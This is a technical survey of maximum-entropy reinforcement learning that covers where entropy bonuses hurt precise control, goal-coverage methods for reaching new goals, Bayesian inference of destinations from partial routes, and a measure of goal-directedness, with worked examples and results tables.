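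The restriction to agents without memory is important. A courier who remembers trying A will go to B the next day, which reduces the average to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 attempts. Eysenbach and Levine compare the problem to a doctor who tries treatments until a patient recovers, but a doctor who keeps notes would have little reason to choose at random between a drug that has just failed and an untried one. The designer also needs to know the probabilities to set the reward. With a reward of log p and a temperature of 1, the courier would choose A and B in proportion to their probabilities and need 2.0 attempts on average.

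Eysenbach and Levine doubt the usual explanation that entropy helps by improving exploration. Other methods can learn random policies without an entropy bonus, and many papers on maximum-entropy methods remove the randomness before measuring performance. If a policy loses its randomness before deployment, it no longer has several routes from the same starting point, and any benefit it keeps must come from training.

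### The price of precision

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, show that the entropy bonus can lead a policy away from the best behaviour even after training has converged. In their simplest example, the agent chooses between two states. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions earn 1 and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An agent that can control its actions precisely should go to the good state and earn 1.

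In the good state, though, the agent can't act randomly without a disaster. The bad state allows complete freedom, because nothing the agent does there matters. With actions ranging from −1 to 1, a temperature of 1 and a discount of 0.99, the soft value of heading for the good state is

0.99 × log(0.2 × exp(1) + 1.8 × exp(−20)) = −0.603

and for the bad state it is 0.99 × log(2 × exp(−1)) = −0.304. The exact soft-optimal policy therefore chooses the bad state 57% of the time. SAC, with its Gaussian policy, went there almost always. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state.

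The agent loses log 10 = 2.3 units of entropy by restricting itself to a tenth of the actions, while the good state offers only 2 more units of reward. The agent therefore prefers the good state at temperatures below 2/2.3 = 0.87. The loss also grows with the number of controls. If each of a quadrotor's four rotors has to stay within a tenth of its range, the agent loses 9.2 units of entropy at every step. At the temperature of 0.2 used in the main experiments, that equals 1.8 units of reward, which is the same penalty the quadrotor would receive for being 0.37 units of distance further from the target.

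Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen in any environment with continuous actions. They insert an extra state in which some actions continue as before and others lead to a dead end. By choosing the dead end's reward and how many actions lead to it, they can make the soft-optimal policy at the preceding state behave in any way they like, without changing the ordinary optimal policy. Inserting such states everywhere can turn the soft-optimal policy into the worst policy for the original task. Because these environments are deliberately constructed, the theorem doesn't show how common the failure is.

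Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that it can arise in realistic control tasks. PPO beat SAC at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. With simplified dynamics, SAC learned to fly the quadrotor quickly, but with more realistic dynamics it always failed. At one moment in the vehicle task, when the vehicle was about to leave the path, SAC steered further away, while PPO braked and steered back. A second critic, trained on SAC's data but without the entropy term, also assigned a higher value to steering back.

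Other differences between SAC and PPO could have affected these results. Zhang and colleagues therefore modified SAC to ignore future entropy in any state where its two critics disagreed strongly. They called this version AdaEnt and applied the same change to soft Q-learning. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations, where higher is better. Hopper is a one-legged jumping robot.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
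|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed temperature | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC with AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

AdaEnt improved both methods on the vehicle and the quadrotor. With SAC, the evidence is clearer for the quadrotor, where the penalty nearly halved and the scores became much more consistent. The gain on the vehicle was no larger than the spread of the original scores. Automatically adjusting a single temperature helped on the vehicle but not on the quadrotor, which needs more precision in some states than in others. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics becomes unrealistic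 when there are many controls.

SAC did better than PPO on Hopper, at getting an agent round a wall, and at swinging a two-part arm upright. PPO got stuck at the wall because moving straight ahead brought the agent closer to the goal, and it stopped exploring before it found a way round. On Hopper, the entropy bonus led SAC to lean forward when a more stable pose looked better at that stage of training, and this riskier pose led to better results later. Zhang and colleagues measured these benefits of exploration in the training environment, so the results don't show that the policies would still work if something changed after training.

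For the same reason, SAC's failures on the vehicle and the quadrotor don't contradict the peg-insertion result. Entropy is most likely to help after a change if many actions work about equally well, mistakes are recoverable and the change blocks only some of the options. It is most likely to do harm if success requires a long sequence of precise actions and a single mistake leads to a state where every action is equally bad, because the policy still receives the full entropy bonus there. Precise tasks aren't always a problem, since a soft-optimal policy can become nearly deterministic where the reward justifies it. The peg task gave a reward of 100 for success, enough to outweigh a considerable loss of entropy unless the temperature is very high.

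The same arithmetic applies to language models. If only one token in 100,000 is acceptable at some point in a text, a policy that always chooses it gives up an entropy bonus of 11.5β. If the policy is instead penalised for departing from a reference model, and that model already gives the token a probability of 90%, the penalty is only 0.1β.

### Policies with more than one peak

SAC's usual Gaussian policy is poorly suited to keeping several routes available. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, the soft-optimal policy has two peaks. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both would often drive the robot into the obstacle, so training tends to settle on one side. When the peaks are equal and well separated, ignoring one of them reduces the objective by only β log 2, or about 0.69β. A Gaussian policy can still vary its route over many steps, because small random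 differences early on lead to different positions.

Dong and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines it step by step into an action. Diffusion models normally learn from examples of the desired output, but this one learns only from the critic. During training, the algorithm takes a noisy action, generates many cleaned-up versions, and weights each by exp(Q/β). The network uses the weighted average to learn which noise to remove. If left and right are equally good, both keep a high weight, and the policy can learn both. On standard simulated robots, the method outperformed Gaussian policies and other generative models trained for maximum entropy, and did about as well as the best existing diffusion methods.

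The entropy of a diffusion policy is hard to calculate because the model doesn't directly give the probability of an action. Dong and colleagues approximate the entropy numerically. Liu, Teng and Ghaffari (2026) avoid this difficulty in *MePoly* by making the logarithm of the probability a polynomial in the action, up to a constant. A quadratic polynomial can give a bell curve with one peak, while a quartic can give two peaks, one for each side of the obstacle. The algorithm computes the constant and the entropy by adding up values on a grid.

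In navigation tasks with several goals and gaps, Liu and colleagues' policy kept using different routes, whereas Gaussian policies, mixtures of Gaussians and a flow-based generative model often settled on one. The method needs much more computation as the number of controls grows. With 20 grid points per control, an arm with seven joints would need 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, points for each state, although Liu and colleagues suggest using sparser grids or random sampling instead. The closed-road argument requires a policy that uses several routes, as this one does, but testing robustness would still mean closing one of those routes after training and counting how often the robot reaches a goal.

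## Does practising a wide spread of goals help a policy reach new ones?

A goal-conditioned policy may be given a goal it has never practised reaching. The robustness theorems for maximum-entropy policies don't help with this, because they concern how random a policy's actions are. Coverage entropy is more relevant, because it measures how evenly an agent spreads its visits or its practice. Several methods raise it by changing which goals the policy practises.

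### Wide practice and precise arrivals

Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, start from the mutual information between the goal G that a policy receives and the state S in which its trip ends. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it has two equivalent forms:

I(S; G) = H(S) − H(S | G) = H(G) − H(G | S)

H(S) is the coverage entropy of the places where trips end. H(S | G) is the uncertainty about the end point that remains once the goal is known. Mutual information is highest when trips end all over the city but each ends exactly at the requested address.

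Suppose a car is given one of four districts as its goal, each equally often. If it always reaches the right district, H(S) is 2 bits, H(S | G) is 0, and the mutual information is 2 bits. A car that ignores the goal and drives to a random district has the same coverage, H(S), but its mutual information is zero. Pong and colleagues don't maximise coverage alone, because nobody could direct the resulting policy to a chosen goal. Writing the mutual information as H(G) − H(G | S) separates the task into setting diverse goals, which raises H(G), and learning to reach them, which lowers H(G | S).

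A bonus for random action can reduce that precision. If random turns take the car to one of the three wrong districts on 20% of trips, H(S | G) rises to 1.04 bits and the mutual information falls to 0.96 bits, although coverage is still 2 bits. Choosing at random between routes to the same address doesn't reduce the mutual information, because S records only where the trip ends. Random turns reduce it when the car can't correct them in time.

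### Changing what the policy practises

The methods below build on hindsight experience replay (HER), which Andrychowicz and others introduced in 2017. HER stores an agent's moves in a memory called a replay buffer and relabels them with goals the agent reached later in the same trajectory, as in the earlier example of the trip past the hospital to the market.

But the agent must still reach a goal, or something similar, before it can learn about it. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a random explorer's chance of reaching a goal falls exponentially with the number of steps required. If the harbour is ten correct turns away and each junction offers three choices, a random driver gets there on average once in 59,049 trips.

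Zhao, Sun and Tresp (2019), in *Maximum Entropy-Regularized Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, kept the usual exploration and changed which memories the policy trains on. Early in training, a robot arm's recorded positions cluster around its starting point, so random replay mostly repeats the easy cases. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy and store its trajectories.
2. Fit a density model to the goals achieved along each trajectory, such as the positions of a box.
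3. Rank the trajectories from the most common to the rarest.
4. Replay each one with a probability proportional to its rank, and update the policy.

With three trajectories, the replay probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. However large the buffer is, the rarest trajectory gets less than twice its share under uniform replay, so the correction is mild. Zhao and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound on a return that gives rare trajectories more weight. Their proof needs positive returns, but the robot tasks give a reward of −1 or 0 at each step, which reverses the inequality. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

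In six simulated robot tasks, the average success rate rose by about 9 percentage points. Roughly two-thirds of that came from picking up and placing a box, where success rose from 39% to 76%. Success at pushing a box was already 99.9%, and sliding improved by only one point. An older method, which has no entropy term and replays the moves the critic predicts least accurately, reached 67% on pick-and-place but took almost four times as long to train.

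DDPG, the underlying learner in these arm tasks, has a deterministic policy and no entropy bonus, so policy entropy can't explain the improvement. The experiment is evidence that rarer data help a policy learn a given range of goals, but it doesn't test goals outside that range, because the test goals came from the same environments as the training goals.

Skew-Fit changes the goals themselves. It uses a generative model, a network that learns to produce plausible states, and repeats these steps:

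1. Draw goals from the model, try to reach them, and record the states visited.
2. Give each recorded state s the weight q(s)^α, where q(s) is the model's estimate of how common the state is and α lies between −1 and 0.
3. Resample the states in proportion to these weights.
4. Fit the model to the new sample and draw the next goals from it.

Suppose 90% of a car's trips end at the depot, 9% at the market and 1% at the harbour. If the model is accurate, α = −1 gives each place a third of the next goals. With α = −0.5, the shares are 70%, 22% and 7%, and if the car reaches those goals, another round gives 53%, 30% and 17%. The slower correction is safer when the model is inaccurate, because α = −1 gives a very large weight to any state whose probability the model wrongly estimates as close to zero.

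Pong and colleagues prove that the goals converge to a uniform distribution over all valid states, even if nobody knows in advance which states are valid. The proof assumes unlimited samples, a policy that has some chance of ending in every state, and reached states that are at least as spread out as the goals. These conditions are hard to meet when some states are difficult to reach, and reweighting can't add a state to the goals if the policy never reaches it.

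Only Skew-Fit made significant progress in a test where a simulated ant robot had to navigate a labyrinth. All the methods compared used SAC to train the goal-reaching policy, so they all had an entropy bonus. This is good evidence that Skew-Fit did better because it chose better practice goals.

They also tested robot arms that worked from camera images. After training, the researchers drew test goals uniformly from the valid positions, a distribution the agent never had access to. Skew-Fit came closer to those goals than the other methods at opening a door, pushing a puck and lifting a ball. A real robot using Skew-Fit opened a door occasionally after three hours of practice and almost every time after five and a half, without any reward designed for the task. The same learner without reweighting began to open the door only after five hours.

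Nobody had assigned those test goals before, but many of them would have been familiar to the robot because it had already practised moving the door to different angles. Wide practice helped here partly by leaving fewer goals that were new to the robot, which is useful but isn't the same as extrapolating to unfamiliar ones.

### Practising at the frontier

Pitis and colleagues' method, MEGA, concentrates practice on the least-visited goals that the agent has already achieved. An extra visit adds most to coverage entropy when the place is rare, because the derivative of −p log p is −log p − 1, which is largest for the smallest p. In the car example, Skew-Fit with α = −1 would choose the harbour for a third of the next trips. MEGA would choose it every time, until the harbour was no longer the rarest place:

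1. Fit a density model to the goals achieved so far.
2. Draw 100 of those goals at random.
3. Discard any that the critic considers out of reach.
4. Pursue the remaining goal with the lowest density, and explore more randomly after reaching it.

The agent can therefore travel precisely to the edge of familiar territory and save most of its random actions for what lies beyond.

If the designer knows the test goals in advance, a variant called OMEGA gradually switches to them. It chooses a test goal with probability 1/max(D − 3, 1), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of achieved goals to that of the test goals. The probability is zero if the agent has never reached part of the test range, because D is then infinite. It rises to 10% when D falls to 13, and to 100% when D is 4 or less.

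Pitis and colleagues tried four tasks that ordinary HER couldn't solve: two mazes, lifting a box at least 20 centimetres and stacking two blocks. MEGA needed almost 100 times fewer steps than the best published method in the simpler maze, and roughly 10 times fewer in the ant maze. Part of that difference may come from the learning algorithm, because the older results used PPO, which, unlike DDPG, can't reuse old data. The comparison with other ways of choosing goals is fairer, because they used the same DDPG learner as MEGA. None of those alternatives solved the simpler maze within a million steps. Each result came from only three runs.

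Another test combined HER with Zhao and colleagues' replay method. The combination produced some successes at lifting the box but didn't help in the maze, because the agent never got far enough to record the rare experiences it needed to replay.

MEGA can also practise goals that don't matter. In the stacking task, its performance became unstable after about five million steps because it started pursuing difficult goals off the edge of the table. OMEGA avoided this by returning to the goals that mattered. Pitis and colleagues expected MEGA's wider practice to make the policy more robust to changes in the test goals, but said they hadn't tested this directly.

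### Coverage without random actions

An agent can cover many goals without choosing its actions at random. In *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Saket and Raghuveer (2025) consider an agent that gets a reward of 1 in any of several goal states and should use all of them, in case some become unavailable. They object to an entropy bonus because one wrong action in a critical state can lead to a dead end, a problem that Zhang and colleagues found in precise control tasks.

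They maximise the sum, over the goal states, of

d(s) − d(s)²/2

where d(s) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state s. With three goals, spending all the time at one of them gives 0.5, and dividing it equally gives 0.83. Time spent anywhere else adds nothing.

The algorithm builds a mixture of policies. In each round, it sets the reward for a goal state to 1 − d(s), so that rarely visited goals give a higher reward, and trains another policy on all the data collected so far. The agent picks one policy from the mixture at random for each whole episode. Each policy can then act decisively in critical states while the mixture covers many goals. On four simulated robots, the algorithm matched the best return among the methods compared, including SAC, and spread its visits widely over the goals. But these policies don't take a goal as an input, so a user can't direct them to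 a new goal.

The best goal-reaching policy depends on what counts as reaching the goal. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being at the goal at an exact time, reaching it before a deadline, and collecting a reward for every moment spent there, and proves that these criteria can require different policies. Suppose a car can get to the station by a main road that always takes 30 minutes, or by a shortcut that takes 10 minutes on 60% of trips but otherwise leaves the car stuck for good. With a deadline of 40 minutes and no discounting, the main road is better. If the car instead earns a reward for every minute at the station and the discount factor is 0.95 per minute, the shortcut is better.

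Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that a policy does well under any of these criteria when its future depends strongly on the goal it receives. They also match each criterion with a form of mutual information that an agent can maximise before it knows its goals. This gives a theoretical reason for learning diverse behaviour first, but the choice of S matters. In Skew-Fit's identity, S is the state at the end of a trip, which doesn't distinguish a fast arrival from a slow one. The main results of Modirshanechi and colleagues also assume a finite set of states and test goals drawn uniformly from it, so they don't explain extrapolation to states outside that set.

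### New levels of a game

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) tested coverage in environments the agent hadn't seen. It used ProcGen, a set of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game, then played new ones without further training.

Zisselman and colleagues first trained a policy to visit as many different states as possible in each episode. Its reward at each step was the logarithm of the distance from the current screen image to a similar one seen earlier in the episode. The policy had a memory, so it could cover a maze systematically without acting at random. On the Maze game, its score was 1.7% lower on new levels than on training levels, whereas the score of a policy trained to reach the goal fell by 38.8%. The researchers suggest that a policy trained only to explore has less to memorise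 because it has no information about the rewards in the training levels.

Their algorithm, ExpGen, combines this explorer with ten agents trained to maximise the game's reward. If enough agents agree on an action, ExpGen takes it. Otherwise, the explorer takes over for a small, random number of steps, which may bring the game to a position where the agents agree. The table gives average scores on new levels. A score of 8.3 on Maze means solving 83% of them.

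| Method | Maze | Heist | Jumper | BigFish | Plunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| LEEP | 6.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| IDAAC | 5.6 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 18.5 | 23.3 |
| ExpGen with PPO | 8.3 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| ExpGen with IDAAC | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 18.5 | 23.6 |

Zisselman and colleagues reported the 83% on Maze and 74% on Heist as the best results on those games at the time. The benefit depends heavily on the game. On BigFish and Plunder, IDAAC, which trains agents to ignore irrelevant features of a level, did far better than ExpGen with PPO, and adding ExpGen to IDAAC made little difference.

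LEEP also trains several agents, but chooses more or less at random between them when they disagree. ExpGen outperforms LEEP, which suggests that systematic coverage is more useful than random action in an unfamiliar maze, although the two methods also train their agents differently. In another test, a single policy trained on a weighted sum of the game reward and the coverage reward did better than PPO on new mazes at its best setting, but worse than ExpGen.

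ExpGen's ten reward-seeking agents didn't practise on a wider range of levels, so its improvement comes from being able to explore the new level rather than from broader training data. This helps in a maze, where a wrong turn usually only wastes time, but Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploring during use could be disastrous in other settings.

### Goals missing from the data

*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tests more directly whether agents can reach new goals. The agents learned from fixed data sets and couldn't explore. In one task, the data showed a robot arm pushing a box around the right side of a table, and the test included goals on the left.

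They bound the loss on new goals by 2R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward, times the sum of four terms:

- the error in imitating the chosen behaviour
- the gap between that behaviour and the best possible behaviour
- the difference between the training and test distributions of states and goals
- a sampling error that shrinks as the data set grows

The bound is very loose. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the return can't exceed 100, but the multiplier is 20,000, so the four terms must add up to less than 0.005 for the bound to be informative. The terms are more useful as a list of things to improve.

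Yang and colleagues also prove that giving equal weight to every combination of state and goal minimises the worst-case difference between training and test distributions. If 90% of the data concern the right side of the table and 10% the left, a test entirely on the left gives a difference of 1.8 on their scale, which runs from 0 to 2. Weighting the two sides equally reduces it to 1. But reweighting needs some data from the left, so the theorem doesn't cover tests on goals that are absent from the data.

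The GOAT method imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage, which lead to better results than the policy's usual action. It discards actions with a low advantage. It also gives more weight to combinations of state and goal on which several value networks disagree, which it treats as a sign of sparse data. The table gives average success rates over 9 tasks with familiar goals and 17 with goals outside the training data.

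| Method | Familiar goals | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT with cautious value estimates | 91.2% | 70.9% |
| GOAT | 90.3% | 67.9% |
| WGCSL (imitation weighted by advantage) | 88.1% | 62.1% |
| CQL with HER (penalises unfamiliar actions) | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| DDPG with HER | 44.6% | 23.7% |
| Behavioural cloning | 59.5% | 21.7% |

Success rates varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. GOAT reached new positions with an empty gripper 98% to 99% of the time, but slid an object to distant targets on only 29% of attempts.

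Yang and colleagues also added the components one at a time, starting from behavioural cloning. Relabelling goals, as in HER, raised success on new goals by 7.1 points, and weighting actions by their advantage added 24.3. The combination of discarding poor actions and averaging several value networks added 10.3. The weight on sparse data, the component closest to coverage entropy, added 4.5, and cautious value estimates added 3.0. None of the components is a bonus for random action. Choosing which actions to imitate mattered much more in this test than spreading the data evenly, though the gains might differ if the components were added in another order.

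Part of the 4.5-point gain may come from extra practice on difficult examples rather than from coverage. The researchers examined 10,000 training examples and found that the weight on sparse data also favoured distant goals and actions that the policy imitated badly.

A simpler experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that a policy can sometimes generalise from narrow practice. An agent on a flat surface learned from trajectories that went mostly to goals on the upper half of a circle, and then had to reach goals all the way round, some twice as far away. Behavioural cloning generalised well when the demonstrations were clean, but failed when they were noisy. An agent trained with CQL on the same clean demonstrations stayed in the upper half. The clean data were enough for cloning because the best policy in every direction is to head straight for the goal, which wouldn't be true in a city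 where a river can be crossed only at two bridges.

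## How is a goal inferred from part of a path?

A goal-conditioned policy takes its goal as an input. Someone watching a car cross a city has to infer its destination instead, from the route so far. A navigation device that did this early in the trip could warn the driver about an accident ahead without asking for the destination.

### Efficiency, not closeness

Ziebart and colleagues infer the destination with Bayes' rule. For each possible destination, they multiply its probability before the trip began by the probability that a driver going there would have taken the observed route.

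The maximum-entropy model supplies the probability of the route. For a driver going from A to g, each complete trip has a probability of exp(reward) / Z(A→g), where Z(A→g) adds up exp(reward) over every route from A to g. If the car has now reached B, all the trips that fit have the same reward so far and differ only in how they get from B to g. Adding up their probabilities and applying Bayes' rule gives

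P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) × exp(reward so far) × Z(B→g) / Z(A→g)

If the reward for using a street doesn't depend on the destination, exp(reward so far) is the same for every g and cancels. The formula also assumes deterministic dynamics. When outcomes are random, the observer can instead multiply the probabilities that the soft-optimal policy for g assigns to the observed actions.

For a small example, let each step cost 1, let two goals be equally likely beforehand, and count only one shortest route to each. After two steps, goal 1 has gone from 5 steps away to 3, while goal 2 is still 4 steps away. The factors are

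goal 1: exp(−2) × exp(−3) / exp(−5) = 1

goal 2: exp(−2) × exp(−4) / exp(−4) = 0.135

so the probability of goal 1 is 1/1.135 = 0.88. Each exponent is minus the length of the detour. A driver going to goal 1 has wasted nothing, but one going to goal 2 will have driven 6 steps where 4 would have done.

The ratio of partition functions therefore measures how efficient the path is for each goal, rather than how close the car is to it. If the car had gone from 12 steps away from goal 1 to 10, and had stayed 2 steps from goal 2, the probability of goal 1 would still be 0.88, although goal 2 is much nearer. An observer who used only Z(B→g) would give goal 2 a probability of 0.9997.

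The 0.88 depends on several assumptions. At a temperature of 2 it falls to 0.73, because a careless driver makes more detours. If drivers go to goal 2 ten times as often as to goal 1, it falls to 0.42. It also depends on the number of routes. On a street grid, goal 1 might have ten shortest routes from A, only three of which begin with the observed steps, while goal 2 has four shortest routes from each of A and B. Counting all these routes lowers the answer to 0.69, because a driver going to goal 1 had seven other equally good routes.

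An observer sometimes cannot tell two goals apart until late in the trip. If the only sensible way to the market is over the bridge, a car approaching the bridge is on an efficient path to both, so the observer must rely mostly on the prior until the car stops at the bridge or drives on. Driving past a goal is evidence against it. A driver who goes three steps past the hospital would have to come three steps back to reach it, and this detour of 6 steps makes the observed path about 400 times less probable if the hospital is the goal. The observer therefore infers that the driver was going somewhere else, which is usually right but is wrong if the driver meant to visit the hospital and found the car park full.

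### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues used data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who recorded over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. A program fitted the GPS readings to the road network and treated long stops as the ends of trips, which gave about 13,000 trips. The researchers discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips.

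The reward had 22 features. They counted the miles driven on each category of road, by type, speed and number of lanes, and the turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. Before trying to infer destinations, the researchers told each model where a trip started and ended and asked it for the route:

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
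| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action by action, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action by action, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy's improvements over the other models are statistically significant but small. The difference is clearer in the probabilities that Bayes' rule uses. The average log-probability of a trip was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the action-by-action model, so a recorded trip was typically about 2.9 times as probable under maximum entropy.

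The fastest-route model did worst because drivers care about more than time. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) cites an earlier finding that only 35% of 2,517 recorded routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. An observer who measured detours only in minutes would often count a driver's preference for a slower route as evidence against the true destination.

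The first destination prediction test used trips that ended in one of five places around the city, with a prior learned from the training trips. In one example, the car was heading west, a very inefficient way to reach any of the three eastern destinations. The model divided most of the probability between the other two, mainly according to the prior, because the path hardly distinguished them.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* sets a harder test, in which the destination could be anywhere in the area and the program wasn't told what fraction of the trip it had been given. The researchers trained on 80% of the trips this time and tested on 1,881 others. They compared maximum entropy with two other ways to calculate a route's probability. A Markov model uses the turns that past drivers made on the way to each part of the city. Predestination, an earlier system by Krumm and Horvitz, divides the map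 into squares and measures how efficiently the car has crossed them. The table gives the average distance in kilometres between the predicted and actual destinations.

| Method | 10% of trip seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, 10 × 10 grid | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 7.09 | 6.74 |
| Predestination, 80 × 80 grid, average | 8.69 | 7.27 | 5.28 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
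| Maximum entropy, most probable place | 11.18 | 8.63 | 6.63 | 5.44 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| Maximum entropy, average | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |

Maximum entropy had its largest advantage early in the trip. From 60% of the trip onwards, it performed about as well as Predestination, which also relies on efficiency and used the same prior in this test. Most of the benefit over the Markov model therefore seems to come from favouring destinations that make the path efficient, which doesn't require maximum entropy.

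The rows marked "average" predict the mean of the possible destinations, weighted by their probabilities. With 10% of the trip seen, this gives a distance error 40% smaller than predicting the most probable destination. But if the driver is going to either the northern or the southern suburbs, the average falls somewhere between them, where the driver doesn't intend to stop. The prediction can therefore have a low error in kilometres, which is useful for some purposes, without identifying where the driver wants to go.

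Even with 90% of the trip seen, the predictions were more than 3 kilometres off. Taxi drivers' destinations are unusually hard to predict because they visit far more places than most people do. Some of the recorded destinations may also be wrong, since a stop to let out a passenger can look like a wait at a long red light.

The study has stronger evidence on generalisation. A Markov model predicted the next turn less accurately when it was given a more precise destination. Its accuracy fell from 85.8% when the whole map counted as one destination to 59.3% when the map was divided into four million squares, because hardly any past trips matched. The maximum-entropy model could use the exact destination because it learned one set of road costs for all destinations, and it predicted 93.2% of 55,725 turns correctly. This advantage comes from sharing the costs, as with the toll booths that shared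 one weight. Without information about traffic and the time of day, the model's accuracy was still 91.0%.

A robot crossing a busy room must also predict where people will walk. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) used maximum entropy to learn how features of a place affect the cost of walking through it. The robot then plans a path that balances its own travel time against getting in people's way. Because the costs depend on features, not particular positions, the researchers say the model generalises to rooms where someone has moved things and to entirely different places. They report a measured improvement from using these predictions.

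### What human observers do

People make similar inferences all the time. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) cites experiments by Gergely, Csibra and others with infants aged six to twelve months. After seeing an agent move efficiently towards a goal, the infants expected it to take the most efficient path to the same goal when the surroundings changed. IRL researchers hope to do essentially the same thing by planning again with an inferred reward.

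Baker and colleagues showed adults animations of an agent moving through simple mazes towards possible goal objects. In three separate experiments, people judged the agent's goal while it was moving, judged afterwards what its goal had been, or predicted what it would do next. The researchers compared these answers with models that combine a prior over goals with a noisy planner. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each straight move or pause and √2 for each diagonal move until it reaches its goal. Better actions are exponentially more likely, as in the soft-optimal model, although Baker and colleagues base their models on the idea that people expect others to act rationally, rather than on entropy.

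They report that the models predicted people's judgements with "surprising quantitative accuracy". They conclude that people infer goals approximately rationally, at least in these simplified displays, and are flexible about what they treat as a goal. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had earlier given a qualitative account of such inferences with the same kind of model.

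Ziebart and colleagues' formula assumes one fixed destination for the whole trip, but a person's goal can change along the way. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down the street, stops, then turns and runs back. She may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and set off on her next errand. Baker and colleagues therefore also tried models in which the goal can change and models with subgoals along the way.

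Allowing for changes of goal can reverse the inference. On a straight road, a driver starts midway between a stadium 10 steps to the west and a harbour 10 steps to the east, goes 6 steps west, then turns round and comes 3 steps back. If the goal is fixed, this route adds 6 steps to a trip to the stadium and 12 to a trip to the harbour, so the formula gives the stadium a probability of 99.8%, even though the driver is now heading for the harbour. If the driver has a 10% chance of switching goals before each new step, the same calculation gives the harbour 97%. If the driver chooses a goal again at every step, only the latest movement counts, and the harbour gets 88%. Baker and colleagues included this last version as a simple rule that judges goals from motion alone.

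Baker and colleagues' experiments also assume that the agent can see the whole maze. If a friend walks towards a café that closed yesterday, we would probably infer that she didn't know it had closed. A model that assumes she knew might infer that she wanted to go to a closed café. The researchers outline a version that infers beliefs as well as goals, but didn't implement it. That version would face the difficulty described earlier, that a false belief and an unusual preference can produce the same behaviour.

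### Is there a goal at all?

The probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 1, whichever prior the observer uses, so they show how likely each goal is relative to the others but not whether any of them explains the behaviour. A runner doing laps of a park takes an inefficient path to every building around it, but the formula still divides all the probability among those buildings.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use maximum causal entropy to measure that directly. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. For a given reward, they compare the predictions of a soft-optimal policy with those of a policy that acts completely at random:

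MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, π_β is the soft-optimal policy at temperature β, and n is the number of available actions. The average is over the system's actual behaviour.

In one example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a reward of 1 and missing it has a reward of −1. The best-fitting temperature is 1.44, at which the soft-optimal policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. This policy assigns the mouse's actions an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible with one choice between two actions.

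Fitting the temperature keeps the size of the rewards from affecting the score. With a fixed temperature of 1, the average log-probability for the second mouse would be −0.13, but doubling the rewards would change it to −0.018, as though the mouse had become more purposeful. MacDermott and colleagues also allow negative temperatures, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too. To distinguish pursuit from avoidance, they suggest giving such scores a minus sign.

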